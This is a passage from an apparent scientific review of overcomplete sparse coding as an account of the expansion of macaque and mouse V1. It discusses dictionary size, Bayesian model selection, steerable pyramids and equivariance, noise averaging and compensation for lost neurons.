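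Comparisons with recorded cells do not settle which model is closer to V1. The 119 filters estimated from macaque V1 neurons were mostly round or slightly elongated, and their shapes best matched the less varied dictionaries. Either penalty could produce such dictionaries. Rehn and Sommer had found that the usual kind of penalty fitted recorded fields poorly. Rentzeperis and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Rehn and Sommer's because they used a different optimization method or because they could test more levels of sparsity.

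Cells in macaque V1 range fairly evenly from sharply tuned for orientation to almost untuned. With dictionaries of 500 elements, all the models had mostly sharply tuned elements. With 2,000, the tuning became broader and closer to that of V1, but it still clustered around one value instead of covering the full range.

There is better evidence that V1 contains cells suited to complex shapes. In *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021) modeled the responses of 1,413 macaque V1 neurons to bars, curves, corners and crosses. Models whose first layer used varied filters learned by sparse coding predicted the responses better than models using Gabor filters, especially for neurons already known to prefer complex patterns. The filters did not compete with one another, though, so the result supports the learned shapes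 as a description of V1 cells but does not show that V1 computes a sparse code.

Wu and colleagues learned a convolutional dictionary, which repeats each filter across the image. Even 16 filters make such a code several times overcomplete, because every filter has a coefficient at each position. As they increased the number of filters from 16 to 256, they noticed that beyond a certain point the new filters tended to resemble existing ones. This suggests that the number of useful shapes is limited, although they judged the resemblance by eye and did not give an exact turning point.

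The effect of growth also depends on the data. Adding elements can blur the boundaries between existing groups in one kind of data and produce new families in another. *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images* (Dodds and DeWeese, 2019) compares dictionaries for photographs and speech, with both kinds of data reduced to 200 dimensions. With 200 elements, the speech dictionary had distinct groups, including elements for the regularly spaced frequencies of a voice and for the sudden onset of sound, while most image elements had similar statistics. In highly overcomplete dictionaries, the sparseness scores no longer separated the groups in speech.

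Dodds and DeWeese also distinguish lifetime sparseness, which is how rarely a given unit is active across many inputs, from population sparseness, which is how few units are active for a given input. In the overcomplete models, lifetime sparseness tended to be higher for images and population sparseness higher for speech. The two can differ because some units may be used much more than others. If only one unit out of ten ever responded, and it responded to every input, population sparseness would be high but that unit would have no lifetime sparseness. The distinction matters for V1 because recording one cell over time measures lifetime sparseness, while the flexibility argument concerns population sparseness.

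### Measuring the gain in bits

In *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, Olshausen (2013) held the error fixed and found that as the overcompleteness ratio approached 10, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values fell and the coefficients dropped off more steeply when ranked by size. Some reduction in the sum is expected, because a larger dictionary can keep all the old elements and use the new ones only when they help. The larger dictionaries brought only modest gains in a more practical test, removing noise from images.

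A smaller penalty does not necessarily mean a more compact code, because identifying the active elements takes more information when there are more to choose from. Suppose that each active coefficient takes 5 bits to record. A code with 20 active elements out of 100 needs 100 bits for the coefficients and about 69 bits to specify which elements they belong to, or 169 in total. For a dictionary of 1,024 elements, the totals would be:

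| Active elements | Bits to identify them | Bits for coefficients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 116 | 80 | 196 |
| 14 | 104 | 70 | 174 |
| 13 | 97 | 65 | 162 |
| 10 | 78 | 50 | 128 |

The larger dictionary would have to reduce the number of active elements from 20 to 13, at the same error, before it saved any bits.

This calculation is somewhat unfair to overcomplete codes. If eight different sets of coefficients described an image equally well, specifying one of them would use 3 bits that carried no information about the image. Lewicki and Olshausen avoid this problem by calculating the cost from the probability that the model gives to the image itself:

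bits = −log₂ P(x|Φ) − D log₂ δ

Here δ is the precision with which the code records each of the D input values, and P(x|Φ) is the probability from the previous section, taken over all possible coefficients. The second term is the same for every dictionary at a given precision, so a dictionary that makes an image twice as probable saves one bit. The formula gives the lowest average number of bits that an ideal encoder could approach if the model's probabilities were correct, and an actual encoder may need more.

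Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki, in *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture*, tested an encoder that learned a few small patterns and repeated them across positions and scales, which let it code whole images instead of separate patches. The code was complete with three patterns, about 1.3 times overcomplete with four, and twice overcomplete with six.

At the same bit rate, the signal-to-noise ratio was 11.2 decibels with three learned patterns and 11.9 with four, a difference of about 15% less error. Two standard hand-designed wavelet codes reached 11.2 and 11.4. The learned codes lost their advantage at higher compression, probably because their elements overlap, so rounding the coefficients causes larger errors in the image. The fourth pattern also narrowed orientation tuning, but increasing the number to six did not narrow it further.

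### Letting the data choose the number of elements

Bayesian model comparison is a more direct way to estimate how many elements a dictionary for natural images should have. For each dictionary size, it calculates the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the probability of the observed images averaged over possible dictionaries of that size, weighted by their prior probability. This averaging penalizes unnecessary complexity. Suppose a simple model assigns equal probability to each of 10 possible data sets, and a complex model does the same for 100. Any data set that both models allow is then 10 times as probable under the simple one.

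Berkes, Turner and Sahani, in *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models*, applied this to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which they reduced to 36 dimensions. They assumed that the coefficients follow a Student-t distribution, which has a peak at zero and long tails. Smaller values of its shape parameter α give sparser coefficients, while large values bring the distribution close to a Gaussian.

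Because comparing every dictionary size separately would have taken too much computation, they started with 108 elements, three times the number of dimensions, and gave each element its own bias toward being small. During learning, elements that explained enough of the data grew, and the rest shrank to zero and dropped out. They repeated this at 20 levels of sparseness.

The surviving dictionaries had about 36 to 47 elements, or between 1 and 1.3 per dimension. Sparser models kept slightly more elements, as expected from the flexibility argument, but the effect was weak. In a separate calculation, the evidence was highest for the sparsest models, with the best result at α = 2.09. Berkes and colleagues concluded that highly overcomplete models with this prior may be overfitting, meaning that their extra elements capture chance features of the training images.

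The pruning method relies on an approximation that assumes a single cluster of plausible coefficients for each image. Sparse codes may have several, so the approximation is least accurate for them. Berkes and colleagues therefore tested the method on artificial data with a known number of elements. For image-like data, it found the right number when the true dictionary was up to 2 times overcomplete, and somewhat too few when it was between 2.5 and 3 times overcomplete. Estimates could not exceed 3 because pruning started there. All these estimates were well above 1.3, so the bias does not seem large enough to explain that result.

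However, that test used α = 2.5, which is less sparse than the model that did best on natural images. In a simpler test with three true elements in a plane, the method kept five at α = 2.1. Keeping too many elements would not explain the small dictionaries, but the error shows that the method can be unreliable at extreme sparseness.

The number of images matters too. Each update used a new batch of 3,600 patches. By a standard large-sample approximation, adding an element with 36 adjustable values would be justified on 3,600 patches only if it improved the average log-probability by about 0.06 bits per patch. On 360,000 patches, the required improvement would be about 64 times smaller. If each update relied only on evidence from its own batch, the method could have discarded useful but rarely needed elements. An animal sees far more than 3,600 patches, so it might have enough evidence to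 keep them.

The preferred dictionary size also depends on the assumed prior. When α is small, the Student-t distribution occasionally produces enormous coefficients, which real images may not contain. Berkes and colleagues warn that this could distort the model at high sparseness. In *Finding the optimal sparse, overcomplete model for natural images by model selection*, Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2008) tried a second prior, which builds each coefficient's distribution from bell curves of different widths. The best model was again very sparse and only modestly overcomplete, though the Student-t prior fitted the images better.

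The agreement between the two priors makes the result less likely to be an artifact of either one. But both assume that coefficients are independent and that elements add linearly. Neighboring structures in real images depend on one another, so a model that allowed for this might fit best with a different number of elements.

### How the preferred sizes compare with V1

Turner, Berkes and Sahani (2008) saw their result as a problem for the standard explanation of V1. In a conference abstract with the same title as the 2008 poster, they compared the result with an estimate that V1 has 100 to 300 times as many neurons as the LGN. They concluded that linear sparse coding models are "not sufficient to explain" V1's overcomplete code.

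The gap is large in layer 4Cα of the macaque, where a hypercolumn has about 3,000 excitatory cells and receives about 30 LGN fibers. For 30 inputs, the Bayesian model's highest ratio of 1.3 gives about 39 elements, and Olshausen's ratio of 10 gives 300. Allowing two temporal dimensions per fiber would double these numbers to 78 and 600, still far below 3,000. Only the Bayesian figure is an estimate of the best size, since 10 was the largest ratio Olshausen tried.

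Few experiments have tested dictionaries close to macaque V1's size. Rehn and Sommer took V1 to be about 500 times overcomplete and noted that this was too large to simulate. Energy-based models have been made 100 times overcomplete, but their units do not compete to explain an image, so we cannot infer from them what a sparse code would gain from being that large.

Alternatively, V1 may contain several separate codes. In a preprint, Rentzeperis and colleagues called the hundredfold expansion misleading because V1 neurons fall into groups that serve different purposes and send their signals along different pathways. Ten such groups, each describing the image with a dictionary 10 times overcomplete, would together produce an expansion of 100:1. The published version drops that criticism but keeps the idea of separate groups. Separate codes would bring each dictionary within the range that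 experiments have tested, but the number of groups would then have to be explained by what the rest of the brain needs from V1.

The mouse is less of a problem because its expansion ratio of 6:1 to 24:1 overlaps with those of the dictionaries of Olshausen and of Rentzeperis and colleagues, even without dividing V1 into groups. But it is still at least four times the ratio best supported in the Bayesian comparison, so sparse coding of still images may not fully account for the mouse's V1 either.

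## How overcompleteness helps a code follow movement and ignore it

The dictionaries in the previous section described still patches, but the image on the retina moves whenever an object, the head or the eyes move. If a tiny movement of an edge replaced one set of active cells with an unrelated set, later areas would have trouble recognizing it as the same edge. Extra elements can prevent this, so expansion in V1 might be useful even if a larger dictionary only slightly reduced the number of coefficients needed for any single image.

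### Invariance and equivariance

A response is invariant to a movement if it stays the same when the input moves. It is equivariant if it changes in a predictable way that depends only on the movement. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, define both properties for groups of transformations such as rotations. If T moves the image x and f(x) is the code, then

Invariance: f(Tx) = f(x)

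Equivariance: f(Tx) = T′f(x)

Here T′ is the matching change to the code, and it must be the same for every image. A list of pixel values is equivariant, because moving the image one pixel to the right moves every value one place along the list. The image's average brightness is invariant if nothing enters or leaves at the borders, but it carries no information about where anything is.

Two filters are enough to get both properties at once. Let one filter have the profile of a cosine wave and the other the profile of a sine wave, with the same orientation and stripe width. A matching grating drifts across them. If its phase φ is the position of its stripes, with 360 degrees for one full cycle, the filters respond A cos φ and A sin φ, where A depends on the contrast:

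| Phase of the grating | Cosine filter | Sine filter | Square root of the summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | 0 | A |
| 45° | 0.71A | 0.71A | A |
| 90° | 0 | A | A |
| 135° | −0.71A | 0.71A | A |
| 180° | −A | 0 | A |

Each response passes through zero as the grating drifts, so a zero from one filter could mean either that there is no grating or that its stripes are in the wrong place. The square root of the summed squares stays at A throughout, because cos²φ + sin²φ = 1. This amplitude is invariant. The pair of responses (c, s) is equivariant, because moving the grating by a phase δ always changes them to

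c′ = c cos δ − s sin δ

s′ = s cos δ + c sin δ

The energy model, the standard account of how complex cells ignore position, uses this sum of squares. Simple cells cannot fire at negative rates, so the model takes four of them, with phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and adds their squared responses. Each simple cell fires once per cycle of a drifting grating, while the complex cell fires steadily. Real receptive fields are small, so a complex cell's response still rises and falls, though gradually, as a moving edge crosses the field.

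### Why a critically sampled code is unstable

A wavelet dictionary contains copies of one pattern at regular positions and at several sizes, each usually twice the previous one. The coefficients for one size make up a subband. A critically sampled wavelet code has as many coefficients in total as the image has pixels, so the dictionary is complete.

The simplest example divides a row of pixels into pairs and records the average of each pair and the difference between its two values. The row 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 has one edge, which falls between two pairs, so the differences are 0, 0, 0 and 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 and the differences are 0, 0, 1 and 0. The averages and differences together still determine every pixel, but a cell that received only the differences would respond to the edge only at every second position.

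In *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* (1992), Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a smoother wavelet. The input matched one dictionary element exactly, so only one coefficient was nonzero. When they shifted the input by one sample, activity spread widely within and across the three subbands. They also slid an irregular 64-sample signal past the wavelets, and the sum of the squared coefficients in one subband varied widely.

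The cause is aliasing, in which waves of different frequencies become indistinguishable because the samples are too far apart. Suppose that a subband keeps its filter's output at every second pixel, and that the filter passes two waves, with cycles of 8 and 8/3 pixels. At pixels 0, 2, 4 and 6, both waves have the values 1, 0, −1 and 0, so their sum is 2, 0, −2 and 0. Moving the image by one pixel changes the phase of the first wave by 45 degrees and the phase of the second by 135 degrees. The first wave's values become 0.71, 0.71, −0.71 and −0.71, and the second wave has the same values with opposite signs. The two waves cancel, so every sample in the subband is now zero.

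To avoid this, a subband needs at least one sample for each frequency its filter passes. The finest subband of a critically sampled wavelet code has N/2 coefficients for an input of N samples, but its filter passes more than N/2 frequencies because practical filters do not cut off sharply. Wavelets can still reconstruct the input perfectly because the aliasing errors in different subbands cancel when the subbands are combined.

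Simoncelli and colleagues call a subband shiftable if the filter's response at any position, including positions between the samples, is a weighted sum of the coefficients that the subband already has. The weights may depend on the position but not on the image. Moving the image by a distance d has the same effect as moving the filters by d in the opposite direction, so the new coefficients y′ are fixed mixtures of the old ones:

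y′ = W(d)y

This is the equation for equivariance, with W(d) in place of T′. The cosine and sine filters are the smallest case. Simoncelli and colleagues also proved that a subband with evenly spaced samples is shiftable exactly when, for every input, the sum of its squared coefficients stays constant as the input moves. A shiftable subband therefore also has an invariant quantity, which is this sum.

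### The steerable pyramid

Orientation can be treated the same way as position. Let g₁ and g₂ be the horizontal and vertical slopes of brightness at a point. The slope in any direction θ is g₁ cos θ + g₂ sin θ, so two filters supply the response at every orientation. More sharply tuned filters need more orientations. Simoncelli and colleagues used filters whose response falls as the cube of the cosine of the angle, which requires four orientations.

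Their steerable pyramid is shiftable in both position and orientation. Simoncelli and Freeman (1995), in *The Steerable Pyramid*, describe a version with any number of orientations k. At the finest level, it has k coefficients for every pixel. Each further level covers the image with half as many samples in each direction, so it has a quarter as many coefficients as the one before:

k(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 4k/3

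With four orientations, the code has 16/3, or about 5.3, coefficients per pixel. This count leaves out a band for the finest detail, which the oriented filters miss. At full resolution, that band would add one more coefficient per pixel.

Simoncelli and colleagues found that the extra coefficients helped recover depth from a pair of images. They made two random-dot images that differed only in a central rectangle, which was displaced by one pixel, as if the two eyes saw it at a different depth from its surroundings. A standard algorithm recovered the depth well from a single subband of the steerable pyramid but poorly from a comparable wavelet subband, because moving the dots had transferred activity to other wavelet subbands. This is relevant to V1, where many cells compare the images in the two eyes.

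The steerable pyramid is not shiftable in scale, meaning that the response of an intermediate-sized filter is not a weighted sum of the responses at the existing sizes. Widely spaced positions require a filter that passes only a limited range of frequencies, while widely spaced scales require one that is compact in space. No filter is strictly limited in both frequency and space, so a code that is fully shiftable in position and scale has to keep one of them at full density.

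### How sparse selection can undo the benefit

The pyramid's coefficients are weighted sums of the image, and no element suppresses any other. A sparse code also has to select which elements are active, and this selection can change quickly when the input moves a little.

Adding elements can make a sparse code less stable. For example, an input might rotate in a plane from one element of length 1 to another that is 10 degrees away. If the code may use only one element, the first stays active until the input reaches 5 degrees, when its coefficient drops from nearly 1 to 0 and the coefficient of the second jumps from 0 to nearly 1. Minimizing the sum of the coefficients' absolute values makes the change continuous but still fast. After a rotation of 1 degree, the coefficients are 0.90 and 0.10, so a tenth of the activity has moved, while the dot product of the input with each element has changed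 by less than 0.003. If the elements were 5 degrees apart, the same rotation would move a fifth of the activity.

Olshausen and colleagues point out that overcompleteness makes shiftability possible but does not guarantee it. The usual energy function scores each image separately, so it has no term that favors similar codes for successive images. Chen, Paiton and Olshausen (2018), in *The Sparse Manifold Transform*, note that the coefficients can vary greatly between frames of a video even when the frames are very similar. Some variation is unavoidable, since a moving edge has to pass from one element to the next.

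### Separating amplitude from phase

One remedy is to build the cosine–sine pair into the dictionary. Olshausen and colleagues describe such a model, parts of which Cadieu and Olshausen had published in a separate paper in 2009. Each element consists of two patterns, φᴿ and φᴵ, and its coefficient has an amplitude σ and a phase α:

x(t) = Σ σᵢ(t)[cos αᵢ(t) φᵢᴿ + sin αᵢ(t) φᵢᴵ] + noise

The dictionary is called complex-valued because the two patterns can be written as the real and imaginary parts of one complex number. For a movie, the model minimizes

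squared error + λₛ Σ σᵢ(t) + λₜ Σ (rate of change of σᵢ)²

summed over all frames. The first penalty keeps the amplitudes sparse, and the second makes it costly for them to change. The phases carry no penalty. When a feature moves, the model can follow it cheaply by changing a phase, but only if mixing the two patterns in different proportions moves the feature. Learning therefore favors pairs with that property.

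Olshausen and colleagues trained 400 of these elements on 20-by-20-pixel patches from nature documentaries. The learned patterns were Gabor-like, and the two patterns in each pair differed by a quarter of a cycle, like a sine and a cosine, although the model did not require this. The amplitudes changed much more slowly than the individual coefficients σ cos α and σ sin α, and steady motion appeared as a steady change of phase. For example, if a grating with an 8-pixel cycle moves one pixel per frame, its phase advances by 45 degrees per frame.

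They then trained a second layer of 100 units on the changes in phase. When a whole patch moves together, the phases of finer patterns change faster. At one pixel per frame, for example, the phase of a grating with a 4-pixel cycle would advance by 90 degrees per frame. Some of the second-layer units learned this proportional relationship and so represented the whole patch's movement. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) makes a similar division for the features of DINOv3, an artificial vision network. The overall size of a group of coefficients indicates that a visual feature is present, and their relative values describe its variation.

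Even four-times overcomplete complex dictionaries had Gabor-like elements, without the ridges and blobs of large still-image dictionaries. Olshausen and colleagues suggest that these more specialized shapes may not represent movies smoothly. If so, one large dictionary might not provide both benefits, which complicates the case for a large V1. The comparison is incomplete, though, because the ridges and blobs were clearest in a dictionary 10 times overcomplete.

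### Smoothing the code in a second stage

The sparse manifold transform adds a second stage without changing the dictionary or the sparse inference. Each Gabor-like element has a two-dimensional position, an orientation and a scale, so the dictionary is a set of sample points in a four-dimensional space. A moving edge follows a path through this space and activates nearby elements in turn. A second stage with a map of which elements are neighbors could represent each switch between elements as a small step.

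The second stage multiplies the sparse coefficients a by a matrix P. Chen and colleagues learn P from video by making the output for each frame lie as close as possible to the midpoint between the outputs for the frames before and after it:

Paₜ ≈ ½Paₜ₋₁ + ½Paₜ₊₁

A further constraint rules out the trivial solution in which P is zero.

In a simple case, four elements lie at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and P has one row containing these four numbers. A feature halfway between positions 1 and 2 has a coefficient of 0.5 on each of those elements, so the output is 1.5. The output changes steadily as the feature moves. One row is not enough for two features, because features at 1 and 3 give an output of 4, and so do two features at 2. A second row containing the squared positions separates the two cases, with outputs of 10 and 8. In general, more simultaneous features require more rows.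 Chen and colleagues used 300 elements spread over a disk and found that 21 rows were enough to recover four points at once, apart from small errors in position.

For natural video, their dictionary had 4,000 elements for patches of 400 pixels, and P reduced the 4,000 coefficients to 200 outputs. The outputs changed much more smoothly than the coefficients, but each frame could still be approximated well from them, so the second stage had not simply blurred the video over time. Chen and colleagues add that no fixed P could give a smooth output if the coefficients changed at random, so the coefficients' apparently erratic changes must have been fairly orderly. *Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022) illustrates the extreme case, in which only one element is active at a time, and uses the second stage to separate two intertwined spirals.

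In this model, the large expansion occurs in the intermediate, sparse stage. The smooth output has only half as many dimensions as the patch has pixels. If V1 worked this way, most of its extra cells would belong to the sparse stage, and far fewer complex cells, or cells in a later area, could carry the smooth signal.

### Building movement into the dictionary

*Group Equivariant Sparse Coding* (Shewmake, Miolane and Olshausen, 2023) introduced another approach, which makes sparse inference itself equivariant. Every element is a transformed copy of one template, for instance the same Gabor pattern at different positions. The overlap between two elements then depends only on the displacement between them, so all units have the same pattern of connections to their neighbors. If the image moves by one step, each unit receives the input and inhibition that its neighbor received before, so the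 pattern of activity also moves by one step. Shewmake and colleagues proved that this holds if all units start from rest.

The argument works only for movements that map the dictionary onto itself. If the copies are two pixels apart, a movement of one pixel leaves the image between two sets of elements, and the selection can still change abruptly. Placing a copy at every pixel solves this for whole-pixel movements, but each template then needs one coefficient per pixel. The experiments used artificial scenes generated from the model's own elements, so they confirm the mathematics but do not show how well such a dictionary describes natural images.

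*Visual Scene Representation with Hierarchical Equivariant Sparse Coding* (Shewmake, Buracas and colleagues) extends the approach to objects whose parts can also move separately. The model in *Disentangling images with Lie group transformations and sparse coding* (2023) instead learns spatial patterns and their continuous transformations as separate components. Such a code might handle movement with a smaller dictionary, because one pattern could serve many positions.

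### How much of V1's expansion could this explain?

Shiftable codes provide an estimate of how many coefficients a code needs for position, phase, orientation and scale. The steerable pyramid with four orientations has 5.3 coefficients per pixel. Its filters are sine-like, so measuring amplitude also requires cosine-like partners, and Simoncelli and colleagues needed five of these to cover all orientations. The four sine-like and five cosine-like filters at each point give 9 × 4/3, or 12, coefficients per pixel.

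Those filters are broadly tuned. The cube of the cosine falls to half its peak at 37 degrees, so the bandwidth is about 75 degrees, whereas most elements in Olshausen's complete dictionary had bandwidths near 40. A bandwidth of 40 degrees requires roughly the eleventh power of the cosine, and therefore 12 orientations. The cosine-like partners need 13, by the same pattern as before, which brings the total to 25 filters and about 33 coefficients per pixel. Exact interpolation requires this many, but six orientations would capture 99% of the power of the sine-like filters, so an approximate version could use about half as many coefficients.

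Making a code shiftable in scale adds the most coefficients. Simoncelli and colleagues used six filters, all sampled at full density, to build a one-dimensional code that was approximately shiftable in scale. Using six sizes for each of the 25 oriented filters would take 150 coefficients per pixel.

| Code | Coefficients per pixel |
|---|---|
| Critically sampled wavelets | 1 |
| Steerable pyramid, 4 orientations | 5.3 |
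| With cosine-like partners | 12 |
| With partners and a bandwidth of 40° | 33 |
| With six scales at full density | 150 |

If V1 and the LGN both use pairs of cells for signed values, these figures are directly comparable with the expansion ratios. Position, phase and orientation could then account for most or all of the mouse's expansion of 6:1 to 24:1. Barlow's totals give an expansion of 57:1 to 214:1 for the macaque, and a ratio of 33:1 would cover 15% to 58% of it. Full density in scale could cover much of the remainder, but it would give the largest filters far more positions than they need.

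These numbers depend heavily on how sharply the cells are tuned, and shiftability does not explain why tuning should be sharp. A set of filters with two broadly tuned orientations is perfectly steerable and needs only 8/3 coefficients per pixel. A fixed set of filters would also give every species the same ratio, but Stevens inferred ratios from 87:1 in tarsiers to 356:1 in humans. If additional orientations made up the whole difference, humans would need about four times as many at each point as tarsiers, and their orientation tuning would have to be two to four times narrower, depending on how exact the interpolation has to be.

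The macaque's layer 4Cα has about 100 excitatory cells for every LGN neuron that sends fibers to a hypercolumn, yet many of the cells recorded in layer 4C respond much like LGN fibers. Sharply tuned oriented filters describe these cells poorly, so shiftability in orientation cannot explain why there are so many of them.

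## Other explanations for V1's expansion: noise, cell loss, readout and saliency

Neither better-fitting elements nor smoother responses to movement clearly explain all of the expansion in macaque V1. The extra cells might also average out noise, compensate for cells that die, make the image easier for later areas to interpret, or direct attention to whatever stands out.

### Averaging out noise

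A neuron's spike count varies even when the same image is shown again. If several cells respond to overlapping parts of the image, a later area can combine their responses, and errors that differ from cell to cell partly cancel.

Let cell i respond with the dot product of its element φᵢ and the input x, plus noise nᵢ with variance σ². If M elements of length 1 are evenly spread over D dimensions, they form a tight frame. This means that ΦΦᵀ = rI, where r is the overcompleteness ratio M/D. A decoder can then recover the input by scaling each element by its cell's response, adding up the results and dividing by r:

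x̂ = (1/r) Σ (φᵢ · x + nᵢ) φᵢ = x + (1/r) Σ nᵢφᵢ

The last term is the error. When the noise is independent from cell to cell, the cross terms average to zero and only the squares remain:

average squared error = Mσ²/r² = Dσ²/r

A complete set of perpendicular elements has an error of Dσ², and an overcompleteness ratio of r divides that error by r. For the three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart, r is 3/2 and the error falls from 2σ² to 1.33σ².

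Shared noise changes this result, but not always for the worse. If all three of those cells fired too strongly by the same amount, the errors would cancel, because the three vectors sum to zero. The harmful kind of shared noise is the kind that looks like a change in the image. Noise in the LGN fibers has this effect, because V1 cells cannot tell it apart from x. If it has variance s² in each dimension, the error becomes

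D(σ²/r + s²)

and adding V1 cells reduces only the first part. The table gives the error relative to a complete code with the same total noise per cell:

| Overcompleteness ratio | No noise from the input | 10% from the input | 50% from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 50.5% |

Even a small amount of shared noise limits the gain, and it is hard to detect. If 10% of the noise came from the input, two cells whose elements have a dot product of 0.5 would have a noise correlation of only 0.05.

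Doi and Lewicki, in *Sparse Coding of Natural Images Using an Overcomplete Set of Limited Capacity Units*, tested the idea on photographs. Their model computes a weighted sum for each unit and adds noise whose variance is a fixed percentage of the unit's signal variance. A second set of weights reconstructs the image, and learning adjusts both sets to keep the reconstruction error low and the responses sparse. The images were 8-by-8-pixel patches with the average brightness removed, which left 63 dimensions.

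At a noise level of 80%, the complete code lost 23.8% of the image variance. There are two ways to improve on this, and they turned out to be almost interchangeable:

| Size of the change | Error after reducing each unit's noise | Error after adding units at 80% noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Twofold | 15.7% | 15.5% |
| Fourfold | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| Eightfold | 6.5% | 6.2% |

Eight times as many units reduced the error by a factor of only 3.8, partly because the small code had already adapted to the noise by concentrating on the coarse patterns that hold most of an image's variance. A code learned without noise treats coarse and fine patterns alike, and it lost 82.7% of the variance when Doi and Lewicki tested it at the same noise level. With more units, the model could also represent finer detail, so its units covered a broader range of spatial frequencies. But the range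 was still only about one octave, compared with two or three in recordings from V1.

In a later paper, Doi, Balcan and Lewicki, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Robust Coding over Noisy Overcomplete Channels*, dropped the sparseness term, which allowed them to solve simple cases exactly. If the input varies equally in all directions, the smallest possible error is

error/input variance = 1/(1 + rγ²)

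where γ² is each unit's signal-to-noise ratio. The formula explains why the two remedies are interchangeable: r and γ² appear only as a product. If the input varies more in one direction than in another, a small or noisy population does best to ignore the weaker direction. In one of their examples, the variances are 1.87 and 0.13 and γ² is 1. With two units, both should represent the stronger direction. With three, it becomes worthwhile to represent the other direction too. On image blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, with units limited to 1 bit of precision, going from 64 to 512 units cut the error from 3.8% to 0.6%.

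The formula can justify almost any ratio, depending on the error allowed. With γ² = 1, an error of 10% requires a ratio of 9 and an error of 1% requires a ratio of 99. The macaque's expansion would make sense if V1 had to be accurate to about 1%, but nobody has shown independently that it does. Coping with noise also doesn't always require new patterns. When the input varies equally in two directions, two copies of the same perpendicular pair of units do as well as any other four units.

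Noise that enters before V1 is a more serious difficulty. Doi and Lewicki justify their model by citing evidence that information drops sharply between the photoreceptors and spiking neurons, but ganglion cells and LGN cells also spike. If a V1 cell received as much noise from the LGN as it added itself, a hundredfold expansion would reduce the error by only about half. The limit would be less severe if several LGN fibers carried the same signal, since V1 could average over them. Knowledge of what images usually look like can also remove some of the noise. Raphan and Simoncelli (2008), in *Optimal Denoising in Redundant Representations*, note that most high-quality results in image denoising have come from overcomplete representations, though in Olshausen's test a larger dictionary brought only modest gains.

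In the mouse recordings, information about a grating's tilt kept growing with the number of cells, so shared noise had not yet limited it. This gives the noise account some support, but the result covers only one narrow task in an animal with a small V1 expansion.

### Covering for lost cells

If an overcomplete code can describe an image in many ways, it may still be able to describe it after some cells die. *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* (Barrett, Denève and Machens, 2016) works out how the remaining cells would have to respond. Its model minimizes reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, as sparse coding does, and does not allow negative firing rates. When a cell dies, its rate becomes zero and the other cells' rates change to the best solution still available.

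In the simplest example, two neurons that inhibit each other each fire at 150 spikes per second, and a later area adds their rates to read a signal of 300. If one neuron dies, the other loses that inhibition and its rate rises to 300, which restores the sum. No synapse has to change, and the later area can keep adding rates in the same way.

Compensation fails when the surviving elements can no longer represent some inputs, a limit that Barrett and colleagues call the recovery boundary. They simulated 32 neurons representing two signals. When they removed neurons at random, the network could compensate for losses of up to 70 to 80%. Capping the firing rates at 80 spikes per second lowered this to 40 to 50%, because the surviving neurons could not fire fast enough. When they removed neurons with similar elements together, compensation failed sooner, and the network lost part of one signal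 once half of the neurons were gone.

Barrett and colleagues' model of V1 had 288 neurons for patches of 12 by 12 pixels, an overcompleteness ratio of 2. When they silenced all the neurons that preferred near-vertical edges, the reconstruction lost its vertical lines if the other neurons kept their old responses, but recovered them if the others compensated. No two neurons in the model had very similar elements, so none had an obvious substitute. Many neurons each made a small adjustment, and on average they shifted their tuning toward the missing orientation.

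Experiments in cats in the 1990s found similar shifts. Researchers silenced small groups of visual cortical cells with GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, and recorded from cells nearby. Many of these began to respond more to the silenced cells' preferred direction, but some responded less. The model with 288 neurons did not reproduce the weaker responses, although a few neurons in a 500-neuron version did. GABA also acts slowly enough that synapses could have changed while it took effect, whereas the theory predicts compensation faster than the interval between spikes.

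Barrett and colleagues then varied the overcompleteness ratio. They silenced all neurons with preferred directions within 22.5 degrees of a chosen one and averaged the tuning changes in the rest. The form of the change stayed the same at every ratio, with moderate fluctuations in its size. In a simpler two-dimensional model, which they could make far more overcomplete, the fluctuations faded as the ratio increased. Because the form of the change doesn't depend on the ratio, the mechanism should work in a code as overcomplete as V1's may be, but we cannot infer V1's ratio from the tuning changes in the cat. A higher ratio only increases the proportion of cells that the code can lose and still work.

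We can estimate that proportion. If the elements point in random directions and firing rates cannot be negative, the survivors have an even chance of reaching every input when there are exactly two of them per dimension. With many dimensions, slightly more than two are almost always enough. Protection against losing a fraction f of the cells at random therefore requires a ratio of about 2/(1 − f):

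| Cells lost at random | Ratio required |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 75% | 8 |
| 90% | 20 |
| 98% | 100 |

Limits on firing rates would raise these ratios, perhaps roughly doubling them. Even then, a ratio of 100 would be excessive unless V1 had to survive the loss of nearly all its cells. Real injuries also don't kill cells at random. V1 is a map of the visual field, so a small stroke kills neighboring cells that serve the same part of the image, including the spare ones. And if the extra cells were there to protect against cell loss, we would expect them in the LGN, where each cell is harder to replace.

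Spare cells also use energy. Lörincz, Palotai and Szirtes (2012), in *Efficient Sparse Coding in Early Sensory Processing*, list robustness to noise and damage among the benefits of overcompleteness, but they point out that a sparse code saves less energy than it seems to. Although only a few cells are active in the final code, computing it requires input to reach all of them. They cite an estimate that more than half the energy used by a spike goes to its effects on the receiving cells.

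### Making the image easier to read

A later area could use V1's output most easily if it only had to take a weighted sum of the responses and compare it with a threshold. Two classes of stimuli are linearly separable when a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to tell them apart. Expansion can make classes linearly separable that were not before.

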